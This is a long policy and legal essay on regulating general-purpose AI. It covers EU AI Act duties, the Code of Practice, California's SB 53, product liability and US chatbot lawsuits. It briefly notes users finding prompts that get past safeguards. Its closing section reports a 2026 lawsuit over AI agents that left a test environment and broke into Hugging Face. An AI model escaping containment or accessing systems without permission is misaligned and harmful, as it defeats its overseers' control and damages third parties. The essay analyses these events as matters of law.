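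The regulator bears most of the cost of writing a rule, while providers bear much of the cost of applying a principle, so an agency with a small budget may prefer a principle even where a rule would cost less overall. A principle can become more precise over time, because companies can learn what it requires from published rulings on other companies' conduct. But with a dozen providers there may be very few rulings, and much of what a regulator tells a company is confidential, so most of the clarification would have to come from published guidance.

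### From principles to rules

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommended that regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, start with principles. Legislators would require developers to meet broad aims, such as making their systems "safe and secure". Regulators and outside experts would closely monitor how developers met them, and governments would urgently build their own expertise. Over time, the law would probably become "more rule-based". Schuett and colleagues considered nine safety practices separately, because the right level of detail differs between, for example, testing for dangerous capabilities and labelling AI-generated material. They thought some requirements could be rules from the start.

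Schuett and colleagues base this advice on the assumptions that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are new, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, which is why close oversight matters so much. Finally, they assume that developers can handle uncertainty, which seems right for OpenAI or Google but is doubtful for a small firm that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably want more rules.

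The EU has since moved in roughly this direction. In 2025 independent experts turned the AI Act's short systemic-risk duties into ten detailed commitments and proposed reviewing the commitments regularly, for example every two years. In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on one of the ten. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, now calls for more specific requirements on biological risk. GovAI found that providers have so much discretion over their tests that regulators can hardly compare the results.

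Progress on expertise is harder to judge. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", a principle that sets no number.

Elsewhere the shift has barely begun. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no developer of frontier models. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and none outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Almost every evaluation body identified in the study lacked the power to act on its results. These governments have adopted the principles without the close oversight meant to accompany them.

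### Why fixed designs and fixed tests fit badly

Coglianese and Crum doubt that detailed rules will ever suit general-purpose AI. Prescriptive rules, which tell a company how to build or operate its product, work when products are similar and fail in similar ways. The uses and risks of general-purpose models have little in common, as Wang and colleagues also argue. Coglianese and Crum cite a study that found at least a hundred categories of use for large language models.

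Regulators often solve this problem by prescribing a result and letting the company decide how to achieve it. A law on car brakes can set a maximum stopping distance without specifying the brake's design. A similar law for chatbots might require a model to refuse 99.9 percent of requests for bomb-making instructions. Coglianese and Crum think regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce such requirements. Slight changes to a prompt can change the answer, and users keep finding wordings that get around the safeguards, so a good score on one set of prompts may not hold for another. Even a model that achieved 99.9 percent would answer 1,000 of every million such requests.

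Their alternative is management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to identify the risks of its own product, write a plan for controlling them, carry out the plan and keep records. The company chooses the measures, and the regulator checks whether the plan is good enough and whether the company follows it.

The argument is persuasive for most harms, but the EU's newest prohibition suggests that legislators can regulate results when the harm is narrow. The July amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A ban based on intended purpose would have missed most general image generators. The amendments therefore also cover a system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and if the provider lacks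 reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The accompanying recital lists possible safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider of a photo editor therefore knows exactly which output to prevent, but not how often its safeguards may fail. Under a similar ban on "harmful output" in general, it would know far less about what to prevent.

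### Evidence from factories and slaughterhouses

Environmental law has long included duties to plan. A 1989 Massachusetts statute requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how they could use less and to write a plan, but they don't have to carry it out. Other American states passed similar laws. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear used data on about 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants in 14 states that had such laws with plants elsewhere, before and after the laws took effect.

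Plants with a duty to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30 percent more than plants without one. The effect lasted for roughly six years and then faded, perhaps because the plants had made the cheap improvements that planning revealed. The comparison with other states makes this better evidence than a simple fall in pollution would be. The evidence's main weakness is that plants reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds. In later work on Massachusetts, Bennear estimated that up to 40 percent of the state's apparent decline could reflect plants dropping below a reporting threshold.

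The evidence from food safety is more mixed. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to adopt plans for identifying the points where contamination could occur, setting limits at each point and monitoring them. Before the change, about 20 percent of chicken carcasses tested positive for salmonella. The share fell to 11.5 percent in 2002 but rose to 16.3 percent by 2005. The same regulation also set maximum salmonella rates, so nobody can tell how much of the early improvement came from the plans.

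The department then had trouble enforcing those maximum rates. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the department could not shut down Supreme Beef, a Texas meat-grinding company, for failing salmonella tests. The bacteria might already have been in the meat the company bought, so the tests did not show that its own plant was insanitary. A provider that builds on another company's model could make the same argument about a failed safety test.

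Critics object that companies respond to planning duties by producing paperwork. BP's plan for responding to oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, listed walruses among the animals to protect, although none live there. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, members of Congress found the same mistake in other oil companies' plans. The companies had evidently copied text about the Arctic, and the officials who approved the plans had not read them carefully.

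A planning duty therefore works only if somebody competent reads the plan and checks it against events. Coglianese and Crum insist that regulators of AI will need ample resources and very good staff. In older fields, inspectors can measure a factory's emissions or test chicken for contamination, but there is no comparable way to measure the chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic. Bennear's results are a good reason to expect that planning will make providers find and fix ordinary problems, but they are weaker evidence that it will prevent rare catastrophes.

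### What Articles 53 and 55 require

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall into two groups. Article 53 applies to nearly all providers and mostly concerns documents. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template

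Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including through adversarial tests in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

These duties are mostly principles, and the duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is especially open-ended. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, makes them more specific. It has one commitment on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. The safety and security commitments amount to management-based regulation. A provider writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it manages risk in general. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable,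 adds safeguards if they are not, and reports to the AI Office before release.

| Duty in the Act | What the Code fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation (Article 53) | A standard form covering licensing, technical specifications, datasets and other items | Little |
| Model evaluation | Reports must include all relevant results and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Which methods count as "state-of-the-art" |
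| Risk assessment and mitigation | Measurable risk tiers, with at least one that the model has not reached | How much risk is acceptable |
| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Whether the model "indirectly" led to the harm |
| Cybersecurity | A list of security measures | Whether an alternative measure achieves the same objective |

The documentation form described in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* is close to a pure rule, and so are the reporting deadlines. Once a provider knows that its model was involved, it normally has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. It must update the authorities at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days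 of resolving the incident.

The cybersecurity commitment is a useful middle ground between what Kaplow calls rules and standards. A provider can adopt the listed measures, or replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective and explain why. This lets cautious companies follow the list without forcing companies with unusual systems to do the same. The list can also last longer than an ordinary rule, because a better technique doesn't immediately make it obsolete.

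The most important decision, whether to release a model, is still governed by a broad principle. A provider may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, using criteria that it has written and justified itself, with an "appropriate" safety margin. Two providers could find that their models are equally able to help with a cyberattack, and both might be complying even if one released its model and the other did not. The phrase "state-of-the-art" also ties each provider's duty to progress in the field, so a method that was sufficient last year may no longer be enough. Signatories agree to read the commitments in light of their purpose in cases of doubt, which makes a literal reading a poor defence.

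CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard "goes far beyond current industry practices". That may well be true of its procedures. Its range of risks is narrow, however. As *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) recounts, the negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights, which would have made providers' costs harder to predict. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess:

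- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but a teddy bear explaining how to light a match would probably not count as one. In the Kumma case, Mistral's clearest duties would have come from Article 53. If FoloToy was building the model into its product for the EU market, Mistral would have had to tell FoloToy what the model could do and which uses were acceptable. The Code would not have required Mistral to check what a toymaker did with that information.

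### Commitment 8 in practice

Commitment 8 deals with who inside the company is responsible for risk. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must define four responsibilities and divide them among its board, executives, operational teams and any auditors. The measure also describes an arrangement that normally satisfies it:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement that normally satisfies the measure |
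|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the company's whole risk process | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run risky activities, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk process and checking it, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
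| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate |

In a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 employees, the chief scientist decides which models to train and also signs the risk assessments. The safety team reports to the chief scientist, and the board sees a summary once a year. To follow the arrangement above, the board sets up a risk committee. The chief scientist continues to manage the risks of the research, but a new chief risk officer takes over the assessments. An internal auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it had planned and reports to the committee. The company then describes this arrangement in its Framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework.

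The measure does not settle whether the safety team could stay in the research department, with the chief scientist deciding its pay and promotions, and send its findings to the chief risk officer. It requires a separate executive but does not mention pay. It also qualifies the arrangement with "as appropriate for the systemic risks", so a company with a very dangerous model might have to do more.

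The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. The report interprets the text by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and applies the EU principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a provision so that it has a practical effect). It also compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist.

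The laboratory's half-measure looks weak on a purposive reading, because people who depend on the chief scientist for promotion may hesitate to report that a favourite model is dangerous. The checklist should help most with questions like this. Like the guidance note in *Rosneft*, it cannot bind a court, but a company that worked through it would have good evidence that it took the commitment seriously.

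The requirements are easier for small companies, where a single board member may take on the oversight and one executive may do the monitoring, apparently even if that executive also runs research. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized company requires fewer than 250 employees and either low turnover or a small balance sheet. An independent start-up with 200 staff, little revenue and billions in investment could therefore qualify, even if its models were among the most capable in the world.

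The other two measures are much less definite. Measure 8.2 requires appropriate staff, money, information and computing power for the people responsible for risk, but sets no amounts, so it is unclear whether a safety team that gets 1 percent of the company's computing power has enough. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. A company can easily run the survey, but nobody can specify in advance what score is healthy.

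Even so, outsiders can use these measures to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with Measures 8.1 and 8.2. It listed no such policy for the other three developers it covered, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Such a comparison would hardly be possible with the text of Article 55 alone.

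### California's published promises

SB 53 takes a different route. It requires each large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company:

- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests whether a model has reached them
- decides on safeguards and uses outside evaluators
- protects unreleased model weights
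- responds to critical safety incidents
- organises its internal governance

The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

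This gives developers a great deal of certainty, because they write most of their own duties. But it also gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one company's framework commits it to having an outside laboratory test every model for biological risks. If the company skips the test before a hurried release, it breaks the law. A competitor that promised only to "consider external testing where appropriate" could skip the same test without legal consequences. Publishing the frameworks limits this effect somewhat, because journalists, customers and employees can see which companies promised little.

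California differs most clearly from the EU on internal responsibility. The laboratory whose chief scientist signs off the risks of their own models could probably keep doing so in California if its framework described the arrangement honestly, but it would struggle to justify this in the EU under Measure 8.1 of the Code. However, SB 53 makes a company's own framework legally binding, whereas a company can choose not to sign the Code.

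The two regimes also describe harm differently. SB 53's duties refer to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues cite research by Gomez and colleagues that found no direct counterpart to either in the EU regime. The research also found gaps in incident reporting, including the lack of any duty to report near misses. The Code asks signatories to consider near misses when they review their frameworks and to include relevant data on them in incident reports, but a near miss alone does not start the reporting deadlines.

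One document can meet many of the requirements of both the Code and SB 53. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a developer's framework might look like, drawing mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. A company that combines them takes a risk, though, because every extra promise it publishes to satisfy European officials may become enforceable in California.

### What signing the Code gives a provider

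The AI Act does not give signatories of the Code a presumption of conformity, which would require the authorities to treat a company as complying with the law unless they could show otherwise. Published accounts nonetheless disagree about the Code's legal effect. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) states that compliance with the Code provides a "presumption of conformity", and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* takes the same view.

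Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. (A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.) The next sentence grants the presumption, but only to providers that comply with such a standard, and only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Article 40 repeats this. The confusion is understandable, since the two sentences stand side by side. The July 2026 amendments should have ended it. Their recital 41 explains that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity" but that providers should be able to rely on codes the Commission has found adequate. (For the second part, the recital cites Article 54(2), which deals with providers' representatives in the EU. The relevant provision is Article 55(2).)

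The amendments also removed the Commission's power under the original Article 56(6) to formally approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. It can still impose common rules under Article 56(9) if it finds the code inadequate.

Signing, and then actually following the Code, has these effects:

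- The provider can use its adherence as evidence of compliance and does not have to devise its own method. In an opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission found that the Code meets Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
- The Commission has promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, as the National Law Review (2025) reported.
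- The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, and the Code's list of objectives includes a warning that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. Veale and Quintais argue that the Code also contains omissions and misstatements, some of which could put a provider at risk if it relies on them. Their analysis covers the general duties of Article 53, not those for systemic risk. Where a provider finds the Code less strict than the Act, it would be wise to follow the Act.

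Companies that don't sign the Code have the same duties under Articles 53 and 55, but must show the Commission that they have met them adequately by other means. In 2025 Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. GovAI notes that the Commission also draws on the Code when it assesses these other means, so a company that doesn't sign may still have to explain each important difference from the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that OpenAI had described how its work matched the Code, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

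Complying with a harmonised standard would shift the burden of proof to the Commission. Suppose the AI Office decides that the laboratory's new chief risk officer has too small a staff. As a signatory, the laboratory can point to its adherence to Commitment 8, and the Commission would need good reasons to depart from its own opinion of the Code, but the laboratory has no legal presumption of compliance. If it had complied with a harmonised standard on the same subject, the Commission would have to show that the standard did not cover the point, or produce evidence strong enough to overcome the presumption.

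That protection may take a long time to arrive. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the relevant technical standards were late. Even then, a standard would help providers only if it were more precise than the Code. If it required only "appropriate resources" for risk management, the laboratory would have a presumption in its favour but would still not know how many people to hire.

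## Choosing between fault, defect and strict liability

A provider that keeps every commitment in the Code of Practice can still face a claim from someone harmed by its model. Its lawyer then has to predict what a court will think the company should have done and how much the company will have to pay. These are different problems, though both are often called "legal uncertainty". Under a clear fault rule, a provider knows what it must do and that it will owe nothing if it does it. A vague fault rule leaves both the duty and the amount owed uncertain, while strict liability leaves only the amount uncertain.

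### How an uncertain duty changes behaviour

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that vague duties can lead a company to take either too much care or too little, even if it cares only about its average costs.

Suppose a provider is about to release a model that might cause a harm of 100. It can choose between three levels of care:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Average harm | Total cost to society |
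|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Medium | 5 | 10% | 10 | 15 |
| High | 12 | 6% | 6 | 18 |

Medium care is best for society. Moving up from low care costs 5 and prevents 10 of harm, but moving on to high care costs another 7 and prevents only 4. The provider, however, looks at its own costs:

Provider's cost = cost of care + (chance of harm × chance that a court finds it liable × 100)

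| How courts treat the provider | Low care | Medium care | High care | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They clearly require medium care | 20 | 5 | 12 | Medium |
| They find liability in 90, 80 and 5 percent of harms at the three levels | 18 | 13 | 12.3 | High |
| They find liability in 20, 15 and 10 percent of harms | 4 | 6.5 | 12.6 | Low |
| They apply strict liability | 20 | 15 | 18 | Medium |

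In the second row, the provider spends 7 more on high care because this reduces its expected damages from 8 to 0.3. Most of that reduction comes from winning in court more often, and only a little from hurting fewer people. In the third row, victims rarely win, perhaps because they can't prove what went wrong inside the model. Low care saves the provider 5 and adds only 2.5 to its expected damages.

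Calfee and Craswell express the two effects in a formula. Let x be the riskiness of the company's conduct, L the average harm at that level of risk, and F the chance that a court finds the company liable. At the level of risk that is best for society, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is:

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The first term is the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for. The second is the extra chance of having to pay for all the harm. The company takes too little care if the result is positive and too much if it is negative.

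Courts or legislators could in principle correct for this by adjusting damages. Cutting damages by a fifth in the second row of the table, or tripling them in the third, would make medium care the cheapest choice. But the usual advice, to divide damages by the chance of punishment, would make things worse in the second row, because the provider already takes too much care. Nobody yet knows how often courts will find AI providers liable at different levels of care, so a legislator would have to guess whether to raise or lower damages.

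Strict liability avoids this problem. The provider takes medium care without knowing any legal standard, and no judge has to work out which safety tests a careful developer would have run. But the provider still faces a very uncertain bill, with a 90 percent chance of paying nothing and a 10 percent chance of paying 100 if it takes medium care. A company worth trillions can treat that as an average cost of 10, but a small one may go bankrupt.

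The result also depends on how many victims recover their losses. If only 40 percent did, the provider's total cost under strict liability would be 8 with low care and 9 with medium care, so it would choose low care. In this example, strict liability leads the provider to take more care only if victims recover in more than half of cases. Since victims must prove causation to recover, how easily they can prove it can matter as much as the choice of rule.

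In the table, a clear fault rule and strict liability lead the provider to take the same care, but different people bear the remaining harm of 10. The victims bear it under the fault rule, because the provider took the required care, and the provider bears it under strict liability.

### The EU's product liability rules

The EU has chosen a defect test, which sits between fault and strict liability. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853), a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, however careful its staff were, but the victim still has to establish the defect. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products.

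Even this date leaves some doubt for software that changes every few weeks. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, including when the change comes from an update or from an AI system's continued learning. A chatbot from early 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a large update in 2027. If product safety law sets no test, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard.

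The directive settles an old argument by counting software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It names AI systems as an example and treats their providers as manufacturers. Information, however, is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot provider could argue that bad advice from its model is also only information. The better reply is that the claim concerns software that produced dangerous text for a particular user, and under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts will still have to decide how far to accept this argument.

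#### Who has to pay

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product, has someone else make it, or puts its name on it. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. The victim can claim the full amount from either, and they can divide the cost between themselves afterwards. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

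If someone had sold Kumma in the EU under the new rules, FoloToy would clearly have been the bear's manufacturer. It is less clear whether FoloToy would also have been responsible for Mistral's model. A manufacturer is responsible for components whose integration it authorises or consents to. Presenting a component as part of the product counts as consent, but merely making a connection technically possible or recommending a brand does not. FoloToy would argue that a parent chose Mistral, and the family would point to FoloToy's own settings page. If FoloToy won this argument, the family could still sue Mistral, provided the model itself was defective.

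Mistral would have a defence if the defect came from the bear's design or from FoloToy's instructions. American law protects component suppliers in much the same way, and its rule is just as hard to apply to a model inside a toy.

A provider's terms of business would not protect it from the family's claim. The directive forbids contracts and national laws from excluding or limiting liability to the injured person, so a clause that supplies a model "as is" affects only claims between companies. A small software company and the manufacturer of the finished product may agree that the manufacturer will not recover compensation from the software company, but the victim can still sue either of them.

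Free and open-source software is exempt when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a product, the company is liable for defects in the software. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges for it or uses personal data for anything beyond improving the software. A researcher who uploads a model as a hobby is therefore exempt. A large company that publishes weights free of charge to attract customers to its cloud service has a much weaker claim to the exemption.

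### What makes a general-purpose model defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including:

- how the manufacturer presents the product
- how people can reasonably be expected to use it
- the particular needs of its intended users
- its ability to learn or acquire new features after release
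- the products that people will use with it

Kumma, a teddy bear intended for small children, is an easy case under this test because no parent expects a teddy bear to explain how to light a match. The underlying model is a much harder case because it also serves adults.

Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman who recently died are suing OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. Under the EU's medical device rules, a general chatbot normally needs no approval as a device, since its maker doesn't intend it for medical use. But under product liability law, foreseeable use counts as well as intended use, and any chatbot company knows that people ask about their medicines. A European court could therefore find the chatbot defective even though it lawfully reached the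 market without clinical testing.

A provider would have to make its model safe for nearly everything if every foreseeable use counted, because it can see what its users ask. If only advertised uses counted, it could reduce its liability by changing its advertising. The directive is closer to a foreseeable-use standard. It covers readily predictable lawful behaviour and reasonable misuse, and gives the behaviour of children as an example. Under the directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice under the chat window that the model makes mistakes would be a poor defence.

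Courts will also have to decide whether to judge a single answer or the whole model. When one airbag in a million fails to open, that airbag is defective even if the design is excellent. But every copy of a model is the same, and a bad answer may come from the wording of a question or from chance. A chatbot might answer a million questions about medicines and get 50 dangerously wrong, while its competitors get 200 wrong. A court that looks at single answers would find the chatbot defective 50 times, but a court that looks at the whole model may find it the safest product on the market and award the 50 victims nothing.

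The directive doesn't settle whether to judge a defect by the model's answer. Under one recital, a company remains liable if it designs a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm, which favours doing so. But the existence of a better product is not enough to prove a defect, so a provider doesn't lose simply because a competitor's model would have answered correctly.

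Lawyers call this liability without fault, but the provider still has to guess where a court will set the expected level of safety, so the directive doesn't escape the problem in the care example. If courts judge single answers, liability comes close to being strict, and providers have good reason to prevent errors until prevention costs more than it saves. If courts judge whole models by a vague standard, providers may overspend to look safer than their competitors, or underspend because victims seldom win. Judging single answers seems better for ordinary factual requests, such as questions about medicine doses, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise. It works less well for a long personal conversation in which no single reply is clearly wrong.

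#### Evidence and defences

A victim must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Since most of the evidence is on the provider's servers, the directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. The victim presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the provider to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can require the provider to put the material into an understandable form.
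3. If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.
5. The provider can try to rebut any presumption.

A recital adds that a victim need not explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. In the Kumma example, disclosure might give the family the conversation logs, the model's safety tests and earlier complaints about toys. Providers lose some certainty under these rules, because they can't tell when a judge will consider a case too complex. But without the rules, many victims would lose for lack of evidence, and providers would have the incentives in the third row of the table.

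The provider can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, that the defect arose after release, or that the defect resulted from complying with the law. The second defence fails if the defect came from software, updates or a lack of safety updates within the manufacturer's control, so a company that runs its model on its own servers will rarely be able to use it.

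The directive also contains a defence for risks that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific knowledge available, regardless of what the company itself knew. AI providers would struggle to use this defence for false answers or for users getting around safeguards, because researchers have described both for years, but it might cover a wholly new kind of failure. Member states may remove the defence for particular categories of products, so a provider could have it in one country but not another.

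#### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A child's burns, or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to the family's home | Yes |
| Family photos that an AI agent deleted and nobody can restore free of charge | Yes |
| A company's damaged servers or business data | No |
| Money lost by following bad investment advice | No |
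| Discrimination against a job applicant | No |
| A leak of personal data | No |

National law or other EU law may still provide compensation for the losses in the last four rows. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that appear slowly.

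### The AI Liability Directive and the attempt to revive it

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to deal with some of these remaining losses. It would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, including, where that law allowed them, claims for discrimination and claims by businesses. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company was at fault, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused the AI system's harmful output.

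The proposal left national courts to decide what counted as fault, except where EU law already set a duty. In the care example, it would have raised the chance of liability without making the standard much clearer. That would probably improve safety where victims almost never win, but it could push providers who already fear the courts to spend too much on care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

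The European Parliament argued about the decision to withdraw the directive on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists and Democrats called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

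Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay for. The comparison helps her case less than it seems to, because the Product Liability Directive will soon apply the same rules to chargers and chatbots. Her point about testing is stronger, because the directive covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, and it gives businesses no claim. If a model under test in California damages a European company's servers, the company has to rely on ordinary national law.

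Experience with the new product liability rules will not help businesses that the rules exclude, although Kokalari could reasonably say that Europe should try those rules before adding more. A short law on business losses and damage during testing would be easier to justify than reviving the whole 2022 proposal.

### American lawsuits over chatbots

American courts are deciding similar questions case by case, mostly under state law. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also declined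 at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

The claim against Google also survived, on the theory that it had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. This may be the most important part of the ruling for model providers, since many of them help customers build products. But the ruling came before any trial and didn't establish that the app was defective.

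No jury will answer that question in this case. WTKS's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with the family. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after what CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) describes as a wave of claims over its effects on teenagers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company partly blamed "potential litigation related liabilities". Those liabilities burdened the company before any court had decided whether they existed or how large they were.

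In *Raine v OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued in San Francisco in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI had been negligent. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed misuse, citing terms that required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited getting around its safeguards. Under California product liability law, misuse excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is not extraordinary for teenagers to ignore terms of service, so the argument may depend more on whether ChatGPT's responses caused the death.

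Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

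These cases show why court rulings may clarify a general-purpose provider's duties only slowly. The maker of a single-purpose product can often learn most of its duty from one or two judgments, but OpenAI may need separate judgments for medicine, violence, children and several other subjects. A ruling on how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager won't give much guidance on medication schedules, and a ruling on either subject won't establish when the provider should call the police about a user. If a case settles, the duty at issue remains undecided.

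### The 2026 intrusions by OpenAI's agents

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out after leaving a test environment. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) explains that LASST relies on California's laws against unfair competition and unauthorised access to computers. It wants an injunction, not compensation for Hugging Face. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

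The computer crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, or causes someone else's system to be accessed. OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. LASST answers that staff either knew or deliberately avoided knowing, because they had switched off safeguards and set tasks that the agents could not solve as intended.

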